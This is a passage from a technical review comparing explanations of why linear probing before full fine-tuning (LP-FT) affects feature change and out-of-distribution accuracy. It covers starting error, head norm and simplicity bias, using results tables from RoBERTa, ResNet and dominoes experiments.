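| 1.41 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0 | 1.00 |

The distance falls with longer probing, in line with Proposition 2, but the size of the feature also falls, without rising first. In real networks, Ren and colleagues found the predicted trends in many settings, though the rise and fall was sometimes hard to see with BYOL and SimCLR, two methods for pretraining on unlabeled images.

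In this example, longer probing always improves the prediction for the OOD input, (0, 1), because the pretrained feature is already ideal.

### When the features need to change

Ren and colleagues doubt that pretrained features are often ideal. Kumar and colleagues proved the benefit of LP-FT only for perfect features, where a converged probe leaves nothing to correct. If the features are merely good, a probe that fits the training data too well may leave too little error for fine-tuning to improve them. If the features are poor, even a random head may be better, because the features need to change a lot.

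Anguita and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, also found that refining features can help. In a simple kind of linear network that they solved exactly, smaller starting weights in the earlier layers let the network both reuse and refine pretrained features, which improved generalisation on tasks that needed only some of those features.

The disagreement with Kumar and colleagues is smaller in practice than in theory. Because of the penalty on large weights, their probes didn't have to fit every training example, and LP-FT still moved the features a little. Ren and colleagues' account is therefore compatible with LP-FT's gain over probing on STL, but it doesn't explain why changes learned from CIFAR-10 images should help on STL.

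### How long to probe

Ren and colleagues tried probing for 0 to 200 epochs, roughly doubling the length each time, before fine-tuning the whole network. They chose the best length by validation accuracy. The table gives their test accuracies in per cent, along with the training accuracy that probing reached. The image backbones are ResNet-50s, and the last row is for a network that classifies molecules.

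| Task | Pretraining | Training accuracy of probe | No probing | 200 epochs | Best length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | ImageNet, MoCo | 59.7 | 76.95 | 84.88 | 86.83 |
| Flowers | ImageNet, labels | 85.8 | 91.30 | 91.65 | 92.30 |
| Flowers | CIFAR-10, labels | 7.0 | 60.71 | 43.97 | 63.71 |
| STL | ImageNet, MoCo | 91.9 | 96.14 | 96.36 | 96.75 |
| STL | ImageNet, labels | 96.3 | 97.45 | 97.37 | 97.70 |
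| STL | CIFAR-10, labels | 75.2 | 86.81 | 84.78 | 87.74 |
| CIFAR-100 | ImageNet, MoCo | 56.4 | 80.43 | 83.74 | 83.81 |
| CIFAR-100 | ImageNet, labels | 62.7 | 84.74 | 84.35 | 84.97 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, labels | 11.7 | 65.61 | 63.99 | 65.97 |
| Tox21 | Molecules, labels | 79.1 | 81.27 | 79.67 | 83.26 |

Probing for 200 epochs was worse than not probing in six of the ten settings, including all three with CIFAR-10 features, but it helped in all three with MoCo features. The best probing length beat both no probing and 200 epochs in every setting, though in seven it beat the better of the two by less than a point. For STL with labelled ImageNet pretraining, the margin over no probing was about 20 of the 8,000 test images. The case for stopping early therefore rests mainly on Flowers and Tox21, where the margins were two or three points.

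The largest effect in the table is also the hardest for the account to explain. On Flowers with CIFAR-10 features, 200 epochs of probing lowered accuracy by almost 17 points, yet the probe classified only 7% of its training pictures correctly. Most of the starting error must still have been there, so a lack of energy can't explain the drop. Label smoothing, which Ren and colleagues used during probing to preserve some starting error, didn't help. Perhaps the direction factor was responsible. A head fitted for 200 epochs to features that barely distinguish the flowers may push the backbone in a worse direction than a random head that can still change quickly.

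A more flexible head can also lower the starting error. On DomainNet sketches, Ren and colleagues compared a linear head with a two-layer one, probing each until it converged. The two-layer head lowered the starting error and reduced feature change in fine-tuning with both a SimCLR backbone and one pretrained on labelled images, but validation accuracy rose only with SimCLR. With SimCLR, the probe's training accuracy rose from 78% to 95%, the squared distance the features moved fell from 4.75 to 4.21, and validation accuracy rose from 61.5% to 63.8%. With the backbone pretrained on labelled images, the probe's training accuracy rose from 86% to 98% and the squared distance fell from 18.0 to 17.7, but validation accuracy fell from 72.5% to 69.7%.

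### Exchanging heads and backbones

Two fine-tuned networks can be about equally accurate but have different features. To look for such differences, Ren and colleagues pretrained a small network on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and fine-tuned it on rotated and enlarged versions of three of the digits. They did this with seven lengths of probing, then paired every final head with every final backbone, without further training.

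Most of the 42 mixed pairs were less accurate than the original seven. Backbones from runs with little or no probing worked badly with heads from other runs, while those from runs with longer probing worked almost as well with each other's heads as with their own. After a short probe, fine-tuning therefore changed the features enough to make other runs' heads unusable, even though each network worked well with its own head.

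This result fits the claim that longer probing preserves the features, but it adds little to the distance measurements. Linear probing has no separate local minima, so long probes tend to produce similar heads. If neither the heads nor the backbones then change much, heads and backbones from different runs should be interchangeable. The experiment also compared runs on the same kind of data. The distortion account concerns whether one head suits both ID and OOD inputs, and checking that would require testing the mixed pairs on shifted digits.

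### Errors that no head can remove

Probing can lower the starting error only as far as the pretrained features allow. *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (Boursier and Flammarion, 2026) studies what happens when the new task needs a feature that pretraining never supplied. In the paper's model, the correct label is a sum of features, each with a weight of 1, and the backbone has all but one of them.

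Linear probing gets the weights wrong here even with unlimited data. The known features are correlated with the missing one, so the probe increases their weights to compensate. With twenty orthogonal known features, each weight ends up about 4% too large. Once fine-tuning begins to learn the missing feature, those weights have to come down, and the known features change along with them.

Boursier and Flammarion simulated this with twenty known features and 4,000 training examples. LP-FT did well at first, but its test error then rose. By the end, it had distorted the known features about as much as full fine-tuning had. They measured distortion by fitting a new head to the fine-tuned backbone and testing it on the pretraining task. Training the head much faster than the backbone throughout, which they call two-timescale fine-tuning, caused almost no distortion.

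The error factor in the feature update equation applies at every step, so a low starting error doesn't limit the total change to the features if the remaining error takes many steps to remove. The simulation is a toy, but it shows that a converged probe can delay distortion without preventing it. Stopping early would have kept LP-FT's good results, and the usual practice of choosing a checkpoint by validation accuracy might do the same.

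### The missing test on shifted data

Ren and colleagues tested only on the task they had trained for, which is the main weakness of the starting-error account as an explanation of robustness. Even STL was not an OOD test in the sweeps above, because those networks were trained on STL images. The probing length that gives the best ID accuracy may not give the best OOD accuracy. Where the pretrained features are good and the shift is large, the distortion account suggests that OOD accuracy should keep improving with longer probing until the head is well aligned. If OOD accuracy also peaked at a shorter length, that would favour Ren and colleagues' view that some feature change helps.

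No later study appears to have repeated the sweep with OOD tests. *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2023) included LP-FT and tuned the number of probing epochs, choosing 20 for a dataset of tissue slides and 120 for one of wildlife photographs, but it did not set out to explain how that number affects robustness. *Early Period of Training Impacts Adaptation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) studied gradual unfreezing, which releases the layers for training a few at a time, and found that the timing of these releases early in training affected OOD accuracy. Its authors suspect a mechanism like that of LP-FT.

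*Lipsum-FT* (2024) tested on shifted data, but it varied the kind of starting head. It fine-tuned CLIP from a zero head, a probed head and the zero-shot head, and found that the choice of head mattered considerably. It also found no significant difference in how much features changed on ID and shifted data, and on DomainNet the features of shifted images changed more. This fits poorly with the distortion account, which predicts that ID features move further. The starting-error account does not predict this, since the kernel determines how far each input's features move.

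Evidence also comes from federated learning, where many clients train a shared model without pooling their data. *A Closer Look at Personalized Fine-Tuning in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2025) compared LP-FT with full fine-tuning when a client adapts the shared model to its own data. In a simplified model, if the clients didn't differ too much, the error across all clients after one step of full fine-tuning was no higher with probing first than without it. In experiments, LP-FT did better at every level of difference between clients. Because the paper compared probing with no probing, its results can't show whether a shorter probe would have done better still.

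*Exploring the Stability Gap in Continual Learning* (2024) makes almost exactly the starting-error argument for continual learning, where a network learns one task after another: a trained head should reduce the initial error, shrink the updates and protect the backbone. But in its experiments, training each new head for a few epochs before fine-tuning the whole network did not improve accuracy on earlier tasks.

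## The head-norm account: a large head needs smaller feature changes

The bound in the starting-error account contains an upper limit on the size of the head, and probing makes the head much larger. Building on this, Tomihari and Sato argue that when the head's weights are large, a small change in the features changes the network's output a lot, so fine-tuning can fit the labels without changing the features much.

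### The two parts of the kernel

The feature update equation used the neural tangent kernel of the backbone alone, K(x, xᵢ). The same linear approximation gives a kernel for the whole network, Θ(x, xᵢ), which measures how much a training step on example i changes the scores f(x) of another input x:

Δf(x) ≈ η Σ Θ(x, xᵢ)(yᵢ − pᵢ)

Proposition 1 of Tomihari and Sato splits this kernel into two parts, Θ = P + F:

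P(x, xᵢ) = (h(x)·h(xᵢ) + 1) I

F(x, xᵢ) = V K(x, xᵢ) Vᵀ

The features h and the head V are those at the start of fine-tuning, and I is the identity matrix with one row per category.

Each term in the split comes from training a different part of the network. Changing the head's weights alters the scores in proportion to the features, which gives h(x)·h(xᵢ). The head also adds a constant to each score, and training these constants gives the 1. Changing the backbone moves the features, and the head converts that movement into changes in the scores, which gives F.

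Linear probing works through P alone, and P stays fixed because the features don't move. F operates only in full fine-tuning. It contains the head twice, whereas the feature update equation contains it once, so making the head ten times larger multiplies a training step's effect on the features by ten and its effect on the scores through the backbone by a hundred. A larger head should therefore need less feature movement to change the scores by a given amount. Tomihari and Sato also credit the smaller starting error and the lower learning rates that LP-FT often uses.

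The account explains only why features move less. For the claim that this improves OOD accuracy, Tomihari and Sato rely on the distortion account.

Proposition 1 implies that, for a single step with a given error, a larger head moves the features *more*. A larger head needs smaller feature changes only when we compare steps that change the scores by the same amount.

### A network with two weights

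The smallest network with a head and a backbone is f = v·b, where v is the head and b is the feature of the only input. A gradient step of size s changes b by sv and v by sb, so the output changes by s(v² + b²). Here v² corresponds to F and b² to P. To raise the output by Δ, the feature has to change by

vΔ / (v² + b²)

This rises with v until v = b, then falls. The table uses b = 1 and Δ = 0.5. The third column gives the exact solution, without the linear approximation. The last column gives the change in the feature when s is fixed at 0.01, regardless of how much the output changes.

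| Starting head | Feature change to raise output by 0.5 | Same, solved exactly | Feature change when s = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.1 |

When the head starts at 10, the feature needs to move only a little because the head magnifies its movement. The feature also moves little when the head starts at 0.1, but only because most of the change in the output comes from the head, which grows more than fivefold. This growth also makes the linear approximation poor.

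If training runs for a fixed number of small steps, a larger head makes the features move further. The claim that a large head needs smaller feature changes therefore holds only if the head is large compared with the features and training stops once the output is right. Cross-entropy nearly meets the second condition, since the error yᵢ − pᵢ shrinks as the probabilities approach the labels.

Tomihari and Sato ran their experiments with Adam, which rescales the steps so that every weight moves about equally far, whatever the size of its gradient. If v and b move by the same amount, the feature changes by about Δ/(v + b), or 0.45, 0.25 and 0.05 for the three heads. With Adam, then, a larger head always reduces the feature change needed for a given change in output, so the experiments should support the claim more strongly than the gradient-descent theory does.

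However, the required change in output also depends on the head. Suppose a head scores the wrong category 1 point higher than the right one. If every weight in the head were ten times larger, the gap would be 10 points, and the features would have to move just as far to reverse the order. A larger head therefore reduces the feature change needed to make correct predictions more confident, but not the change needed to correct a misclassified example.

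### Why probing makes the head larger

Cross-entropy loss falls as the correct category's score moves further ahead of the others. With two categories, if the correct one leads by 1, the loss is 0.31. Doubling the head's weights doubles the lead and cuts the loss to 0.13. If a head classifies every training example correctly, scaling up its weights therefore always reduces the loss, and no finite size minimizes it. For a misclassified example, scaling up has the opposite effect. If the correct category trails by 1, doubling the weights raises the loss from 1.31 to 2.13.

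Tomihari and Sato derive the general version. Write ‖vₖ‖ for the length of the head's weights for category k, and τᵢₖ for the angle between those weights and the features of example i. The derivative of the loss with respect to that length is proportional to

Σ (pᵢₖ − yᵢₖ) ‖h(xᵢ)‖ cos τᵢₖ

Once the weights for each category point toward that category's features and away from those of other categories, every term is negative and the norm grows.

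They measured this on RoBERTa-base, a language model with 125 million weights. In two of their datasets, CB and RTE, the task is to judge whether one piece of text implies another. CB has three categories and 225 training examples, while RTE has two categories and 2,241 training examples. Probing raised the head norm from 0.95 to 24.8 on CB and from 0.78 to 31.0 on RTE. Full fine-tuning from a random head barely changed the norm, which ended at 0.96 on CB and 0.78 on RTE.

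Tomihari and Sato give two reasons why the head grows so much more in probing than in full fine-tuning. First, full fine-tuning can fit the training set almost perfectly, and the errors that drive the growth then disappear. Probing usually can't fit it that well. Second, only the head can change in probing, so it has to change more. The first reason is incomplete, because when a probe can't classify everything correctly, its mistakes eventually stop the growth. Tomihari and Sato also penalized large weights in probing, which limits the growth too.

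Their set-up suggests two more reasons. First, RoBERTa's pretrained features for different texts point in almost the same direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.997 on CB, so a head may need large weights to magnify the small differences between them. Second, Tomihari and Sato fitted the probe with a standard logistic regression solver, but full fine-tuning on CB took only about 150 steps at a learning rate of 0.00005. With Adam, each weight could move by roughly 0.0075 in total from a typical random starting size of about 0.02. A head trained this way could not have grown 26-fold, even if larger weights would have reduced the loss.

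A network is 99% confident in one of two categories when that category's score is about 4.6 higher than the other's. On RTE, a head with a norm of 0.78 turns one unit of feature movement into a gap of at most 1.1, so an example on the boundary would have to move at least 4.2 units to reach 99% confidence. With a norm of 31.0, it might need to move only 0.1 units.

### Measurements on RoBERTa

The next table gives results for CB, RTE and two other tasks: BoolQ, which consists of yes-or-no questions, and WiC, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Feature change is the distance between the features before and after fine-tuning. The share of F is the size of the score change that passes through the backbone in the first training step, divided by the size of the whole score change. (It can slightly exceed 1, because the two parts can partly cancel.)

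| Dataset | Head norm, FT | Head norm, LP | Feature change, FT | Feature change, LP-FT | Share of F, FT | Share of F, LP-FT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CB | 0.96 | 24.8 | 22.1 | 12.0 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| RTE | 0.78 | 31.0 | 21.6 | 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.99 |
| BoolQ | 0.80 | 12.7 | 22.3 | 2.3 | 0.21 | 0.99 |
| WiC | 0.80 | 32.1 | 20.8 | 2.3 | 0.22 | 1.00 |

The features moved much less under LP-FT than under full fine-tuning on every task except CB, where they moved about half as far. On CB, LP-FT also used a learning rate ten times lower. On the other three tasks, LP-FT took more steps per epoch because it used smaller batches, but the learning rates were equal, so they can't explain the smaller movement. A smaller starting error could explain it, since probing reduces the error as well as enlarging the head. Tomihari and Sato tested the effect of head size more directly by rescaling the head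 before fine-tuning.

Comparing datasets gives the account little support. Probing produced a head norm of 132 on SST-2, a set of film reviews, and 11 on MRPC, a set of sentence pairs. Yet LP-FT moved the features more on SST-2 (7.0 units) than on MRPC (1.8 units). The tasks differ in many other ways, but head norm isn't the only thing that determines feature change.

In the odd case of WSC, a task about what pronouns refer to, probing shrank the head almost to zero. LP-FT then moved the features nearly as far as full fine-tuning did, 7.3 units against 9.1. The head-norm account predicts this, but a head near zero also leaves the starting error at its untrained level. The networks don't seem to have learned the task. LP, FT and LP-FT all scored 63.46% with every random seed, probably because they always gave the more common answer.

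The kernel results agree with the quadratic rule only roughly. F was 522 times larger after probing on CB, 295 times on RTE, 360 times on BoolQ and about 5,400 times on WiC. These increases range from a fifth of the square of the norm's growth to a little over three times that square. The rule is exact only when the head's direction stays fixed as its norm grows, and probing changes the direction too.

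The share of F is about 0.2 with a random head, which suggests that full fine-tuning should mostly change the head at first. But in the trained networks, the backbone changed instead. On CB, the head norm rose by 1% and plots showed the head's weights almost where they began, while the features had formed a separate cluster for each category.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains small added matrices instead of the backbone's own weights, is an even clearer example. Its share of F on CB was 0.0004, yet it moved the features 19.2 units, nearly as far as full fine-tuning. The kernel describes plain gradient descent near the starting weights, whereas Adam takes steps of ordinary size even on weights with tiny gradients, and the backbone has far more weights than the head. The share of F at the start is therefore a poor guide to which part of the network will change.

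Tomihari and Sato also used each kernel directly as a classifier. On CB, the kernel from the probed head reached 86.3% test accuracy and the kernel from the random head reached 79.8%. They took this as a sign that the kernel captures the data better after probing. But the CB test set has 57 examples, so the difference is about four examples. The probed head's kernel also did better on BoolQ (61.2% to 57.2%), but it did worse on RTE (51.2% to 53.0%) and WiC (56.4% to 59.0%).

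### Accuracy on shifted reviews

To measure OOD accuracy, Tomihari and Sato trained RoBERTa to label Amazon reviews as positive, negative or neutral, then tested it on three other sentiment datasets: Dynasent (a benchmark designed to be difficult), SemEval (tweets) and SST-5 (film reviews). Accuracies are percentages averaged over five runs. LP-LoRA is linear probing followed by LoRA.

| Method | Amazon (ID) | Dynasent | SemEval | SST-5 | OOD average |
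|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LP | 83.0 | 42.7 | 50.0 | 56.8 | 49.8 |
| FT | 88.7 | 44.3 | 52.2 | 72.5 | 56.4 |
| LP-FT | 88.9 | 45.4 | 52.0 | 73.8 | 57.1 |
| LoRA | 86.1 | 46.7 | 55.3 | 72.9 | 58.3 |
| LP-LoRA | 88.2 | 43.4 | 48.8 | 72.3 | 54.8 |

LP-FT beat full fine-tuning by about a point on Dynasent and SST-5 and did slightly worse on SemEval. The standard deviations range from 0.8 to 2.7 points, so none of these differences is reliable. The average gain of 0.7 points is much smaller than the 9.6 points that Kumar and colleagues found on images.

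Linear probing also scored lower than full fine-tuning on all three OOD sets, by almost 16 points on SST-5. Kumar and colleagues expected probing to beat full fine-tuning when the pretrained features are good and the shift is large. RoBERTa's features evidently needed to change for this task, so the task is a weak test of any account that attributes robustness to preserving pretrained features.

On the OOD sets, full fine-tuning moved the features 17 to 18 units and LP-FT moved them only about 2, but LP-FT was almost no more accurate. LoRA moved the features 7 to 9 units and LP-LoRA about 2, but LoRA was more accurate on every OOD set, by 3.5 points on average. If less feature change were enough to improve robustness, LP-LoRA should have been more accurate than LoRA.

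Feature distortion, in the sense of uneven movement, was mild. Full fine-tuning moved the features of Amazon reviews 19.4 units, which was 5% to 15% further than it moved those of the OOD sets. Kumar and colleagues measured a similar gap, 13%, on Living-17. Under LP-FT, the Dynasent features moved slightly further than the Amazon ones.

Tomihari and Sato add that LP-FT separates the categories better than full fine-tuning on OOD data, as measured by Fisher's discriminant ratio, which compares the distance between categories with the spread within them. In their results, LP-FT has a higher ratio on Dynasent (2.20 against 2.03) but a lower one on SemEval (1.45 against 1.49) and SST-5 (20.2 against 22.6).

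### How close fine-tuning is to linear

Tomihari and Sato name three limits of their study. It relies on the linear approximation, it treats fine-tuning as one epoch of gradient descent, and it tests only language tasks. Their proof is even more restrictive than the second limit suggests, since it treats the epoch as a single step on the whole training set, while the experiments ran for ten epochs.

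In *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification*, Plenk, Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues (2026) clarified when the linear approximation holds for very wide networks trained with cross-entropy. If each label gives one category a probability of exactly 1, a perfect fit requires infinite scores, and the weights eventually leave the region where the approximation works. They proved that the weights stay in this region if training penalizes movement away from the starting weights or uses labels that give every category some probability, as label smoothing does. In either case, the approximation error throughout training shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the network's width.

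The property of cross-entropy that enlarges a probed head can therefore also undermine the approximation used to analyse that head. But the theorem covers networks that start from random weights, so it applies to fine-tuning only by analogy.

Sun and Raskutti (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization*, proved that a pretrained transformer like RoBERTa, if wide enough, stays close to its linear approximation during fine-tuning with early stopping. Their theory also covers networks with layers added after pretraining, such as a new head. However, it assumes squared error on a numerical target, so the runaway scores of cross-entropy don't arise. It also doesn't show whether a real model is wide enough.

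The most relevant measurements for that are in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues, 2026). They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base with LoRA and compared its predictions with those of its linear approximation, while varying a penalty on distance from the pretrained weights. The gap in the table is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. Both tasks have two categories. CoLA is about whether sentences are grammatical, and SST-2 is the set of film reviews.

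| Penalty | CoLA gap | CoLA accuracy | SST-2 gap | SST-2 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.21 | 79.7 | 0.54 | 91.6 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 80.2 | 0.55 | 92.8 |
| 10 | 0.14 | 79.6 | 0.43 | 91.2 |
| 50 | 0.11 | 74.6 | 0.32 | 89.3 |

A gap of 0.54 would result if one model were certain of an answer and the other gave it a probability of 58%, so fine-tuning on SST-2 without a penalty was far from linear. A strong penalty narrowed the gap but did not close it, and the strongest one reduced accuracy. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues emphasise that moderate penalties bring the two models closer with little loss of accuracy, and agree that ordinary fine-tuning is not always in the linear regime.

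In their theory, the product of the starting error and the outputs' sensitivity to the weights bounds how far the weights can move. Probing reduces the starting error, but a larger head makes the outputs more sensitive to the backbone, so the bound doesn't determine whether LP-FT is closer to linear than full fine-tuning is.

### The relative size of the layers

Even when a large head keeps the features from changing, the network may not make the best use of pretraining. Anguita and colleagues examined this in diagonal linear networks, where each input dimension is multiplied by one weight w in the first layer and one weight v in the head. After pretraining, they kept the first layer and reset every head weight to the same size.

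As in the network with two weights, training changes the product wv at a rate proportional to w² + v². Pretraining leaves w large for the dimensions that were useful for its task. If the head is small, those dimensions learn fastest, so fine-tuning favours solutions that use them. If the head is very large, v² is much larger than w², and all dimensions learn at nearly the same rate. Fine-tuning then barely changes the features, but it also no longer favours solutions that use the dimensions pretraining made large.

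Anguita and colleagues call this the lazy, pretraining-independent regime, where "lazy" means that training relies on fixed features. It is one of four regimes, which differ in whether fine-tuning learns new features and whether pretraining influences the result:

- A very large head, or very large starting weights throughout the network, produces the regime just described.
- When the first layer dominates and the head is small, fine-tuning reuses the pretrained features with little change. This worked best when the new task needed all the same features.
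- When pretraining starts with a small first layer, fine-tuning can pick out a few new features but gains little from the old ones. This worked best when the tasks had no features in common.
- Intermediate settings allow some reuse and some refinement, which worked best when the new task needed only a subset of the old features.

They also proved that no setting gives both the strongest reliance on pretraining and the strongest preference for a few features. The result extends earlier work. *Inductive biases of multi-task learning and finetuning* (Lippl and Lindsey, 2023) analysed the case where pretraining starts from weights close to zero, and varying the relative size of the layers revealed regimes that do not occur in that case.

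In terms of Proposition 1, w² belongs to P and v² belongs to F. Tomihari and Sato treat it as an advantage that F dominates after probing, but in the diagonal network this dominance erases the influence of pretraining. Both results can be right because F depends only on the raw inputs and the head in the diagonal network, while in RoBERTa it also depends on the pretrained backbone. In RoBERTa, F can therefore carry information from pretraining even when P is negligible.

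Anguita and colleagues tested the idea on a ResNet-18, an eighteen-layer image network. They pretrained it on 98 of the 100 categories in CIFAR-100 and fine-tuned it on the other two, repeating this for fifty random choices of categories. Shrinking the head before fine-tuning improved test accuracy when the number of training examples was intermediate. The features also occupied fewer dimensions after fine-tuning, nearly all of them from pretraining, as the theory predicts for the intermediate regime.

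This counts against a general rule that larger heads are better, but it doesn't refute the head-norm account of LP-FT. Anguita and colleagues rescaled the head without probing it, so their larger head had neither a better direction nor a smaller starting error. They also tested only on ID data, where refining the features may help more than preserving them.

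## The simplicity bias account: the head decides which features are used

The explanations so far concern how far the features move during full fine-tuning, but Trivedi and colleagues looked at which features the finished network relies on. They argue that fine-tuning from a random head tends to produce a network that relies on the features that most easily predict the training labels, even when pretraining has supplied better features. LP-FT stays close to the probe, so the finished network relies on the same features as the probe. In their view, a good adaptation method has to limit both this simplicity bias and feature distortion.

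### Simplicity bias in networks trained from scratch

In this account, a feature can be any property of an input that helps predict its label, such as colour or shape, and not only a number that a backbone computes. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, counted a feature as simpler if a decision boundary needs fewer straight pieces to get the best accuracy possible from that feature alone. Their example is telling white swans from bears. A single cut-off on colour works for everything except polar bears, while shape works for nearly every picture but needs a more complicated boundary.

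To find out which kind of feature networks use, Shah and colleagues made images with an MNIST digit above a CIFAR-10 photograph. Images in one category had a zero above a car, and those in the other had a one above a truck. Either half was enough to do the task well. GoogLeNet, one of the four types of network tested, could classify the photographs alone with 95.4% accuracy. All four reached 100% on the combined images. Shah and colleagues then shuffled the digits across the test images and, separately, the photographs. Shuffling the digits reduced the networks' accuracy to chance, while shuffling the photographs left their outputs practically unchanged.

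The bias was just as strong in artificial numerical data. Networks used one simple feature and none of the 249 complex ones. They also used a simple feature that allowed only 95% accuracy rather than complex features that allowed 100%. Averaging several networks did not remove the bias, and neither did adversarial training, which trains a network on inputs altered to cause errors.

Shah and colleagues suspect that the features that fail on shifted data, such as an image's background, are often simple. This would explain why small shifts can do so much harm. However, their networks started from random weights. A pretrained backbone may already represent complex features well, in which case the head could determine which features the network uses.

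### How the starting head could matter

A small calculation illustrates this. Suppose a network receives two numbers, a digit signal and a photo signal. The backbone multiplies each signal by its own weight, and the head multiplies each result by another weight and adds the two products. The backbone starts with weights of 0.25 for the digit signal and 1 for the photo signal, as it might after pretraining on photographs. The training input is (3, 1), with label 1. The digit signal is three times as strong, so it is easier to learn from. In the test input, (−3, 1), the digit signal conflicts with the photo signal. The correct label is still 1, so a positive prediction counts as right.

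With squared error and very small training steps, the results are as follows.

| Procedure | Final backbone | Digit's share of the training prediction | Prediction for (−3, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LP from a head of 0 | (0.25, 1.00) | 36% | 0.28 |
| LP-FT | (0.25, 1.00) | 36% | 0.28 |
| FT from a head of 0 | (0.46, 1.09) | 54% | −0.09 |
| LP-FT from a head that uses only the digit | (0.25, 1.00) | 100% | −1.00 |

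In full fine-tuning, the head and backbone weights for each signal speed up each other's growth, and the stronger signal gains more from this feedback. The backbone's digit weight nearly doubles while its photo weight rises by only 9%, and the network misclassifies the test input. Linear probing doesn't have this feedback because the backbone is frozen.

The last row shows the danger of relying on a probe. If the head fits the training label using the digit alone, no error remains and fine-tuning never starts using the photo. Trivedi and colleagues similarly argue that once a probe on a real network has found a low-loss solution based on simple features, later gradients may not reach the complex ones. They therefore recommend correcting simplicity bias during probing.

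### The dominoes test

Trivedi and colleagues adapted Shah and colleagues' stacked images to pretrained networks. In their "dominoes", each of the ten CIFAR-10 categories is paired with its own digit, so a bird usually appears with a 2. The photograph always determines the label, and the digit matches that label in 95%, 99% or 100% of the training images.

They used the ResNet-50 pretrained with MoCo-v2 and averaged the results over three runs. For the OOD tests, they replaced the CIFAR-10 photographs with ones from STL. In one test the digits still matched the labels, and in the other they were random. A network that relies on the digits should do well on the first test and badly on the second. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

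| Matching digits in training | Digits in OOD test | LP | FT | LP-FT | Training from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | Matching | 91.6 | 98.1 | 97.9 | 91.2 |
| 95% | Random | 79.1 | 60.2 | 84.2 | 18.2 |
| 99% | Matching | 93.9 | 99.3 | 94.8 | 96.0 |
| 99% | Random | 78.6 | 36.3 | 78.1 | 12.0 |
| 100% | Matching | 95.1 | 97.9 | 95.9 | 94.4 |
| 100% | Random | 77.0 | 27.0 | 75.5 | 10.6 |

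Full fine-tuning produced a strong reliance on digits. When every training digit matched, randomizing the test digits cut its accuracy from 97.9% to 27.0%. Training from scratch did even worse, ending close to the 10% expected from guessing. Linear probing was much less affected, but as the training digits became more reliable, it did better on matching digits and slightly worse on random ones.

LP-FT had the best accuracy on random digits when the digit matched the label in 95% of training images, but fell slightly behind linear probing at 99% and 100%. This is probably because fewer training images have the wrong digit at these higher rates. Only those images penalise a network for relying on the digit, and their influence depends on how much of the remaining error comes from them.

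Suppose a network gives the correct category a probability of 99% when the digit matches and 50% when it doesn't. If 5% of the digits are wrong, those images account for more than 70% of the total error, measured as the probability not given to the correct category. Fine-tuning can then reduce the loss substantially by making better use of the photograph. If 1% are wrong, they account for about a third of the error. If none are wrong, relying more on the digit can only reduce the training loss, so fine-tuning moves the network away from the probe in a harmful direction.

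At 95%, full fine-tuning from a random head used the same contradictory images and still reached only 60.2% on random digits. The starting head evidently matters even when the training data include such images.

It is less clear that LP-FT reduced simplicity bias at 95%, as Trivedi and colleagues suggest it did. LP-FT scored 5.1 points higher than linear probing when the digits were random and 6.4 points higher when they matched. The gap between the two tests, a rough measure of reliance on digits, was 12.5 points for linear probing and 13.7 for LP-FT. Fine-tuning may have improved the network's recognition of the photographs without much changing its use of the digits.

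Later work on language models also suggests that fine-tuning increases reliance on shortcuts, which are cues that predict the training labels but fail elsewhere. *Belief-Sim* (2026) measured how often a model's answer changed when a shortcut was removed or altered. The answer almost never changed when only the head was trained, but it changed more often with full fine-tuning, in one case for 11% of examples.

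Sun and Troitskii (2026), in *Shortcuts in the Tail*, found that they could remove part of the problem after training by breaking the change in the weights into components and discarding the smallest ones. On CivilComments, a dataset of toxic and neutral comments, this cut the accuracy gap between groups by a factor of up to five and lowered accuracy by less than two points. Neither result shows what happens when full fine-tuning follows a probe.

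### Three probes that make shortcuts harder to use

If LP-FT inherits what its probe relies on, a better probe should give a better final network. Trivedi and colleagues tried three changes to the probing stage and left the fine-tuning stage as it was:

- Virtual adversarial training finds the small change to an image's features that most alters the probe's predictions, then trains the probe to make similar predictions before and after the change.
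- Uncertainty-driven perturbation changes the features in the direction that makes the probe least certain, then trains it on the result. The aim is a boundary with a wide margin, which should require more than the simplest feature.
- The third method trains 5, 10 or 20 sparse probes, each using only some of the features, and averages their weights. Because the probes may depend on different features, the average should depend less on any single one.

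All three work on the backbone's output and not on the pixels, so they cost little.

On the dominoes, the modified probes raised LP-FT's accuracy on random digits by at least two points at every level of correlation. When Trivedi and colleagues applied the first two methods during fine-tuning instead, the results were worse, by up to four points for uncertainty-driven perturbation. This fits their argument that the correction has to come early.

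The results on ordinary datasets were mixed. In the next table, the CIFAR-10 figure is the average of the results on STL and CIFAR-10.1, and CKA compares the features of ID images before and after training.

| Probe before full fine-tuning | CIFAR-10 OOD | CKA | DomainNet OOD | CKA | Living-17 OOD | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.5 | 0.683 | 45.2 | 0.609 | 71.7 | 0.785 |
| Ordinary | 86.8 | 0.785 | 79.9 | 0.922 | 82.6 | 0.989 |
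| Virtual adversarial | 89.0 | 0.784 | 80.1 | 0.937 | 82.5 | 0.989 |
| Uncertainty-driven | 88.5 | 0.776 | 79.7 | 0.966 | 82.7 | 0.989 |
| Averaged sparse | 88.9 | 0.781 | 80.1 | 0.928 | 81.6 | 0.985 |

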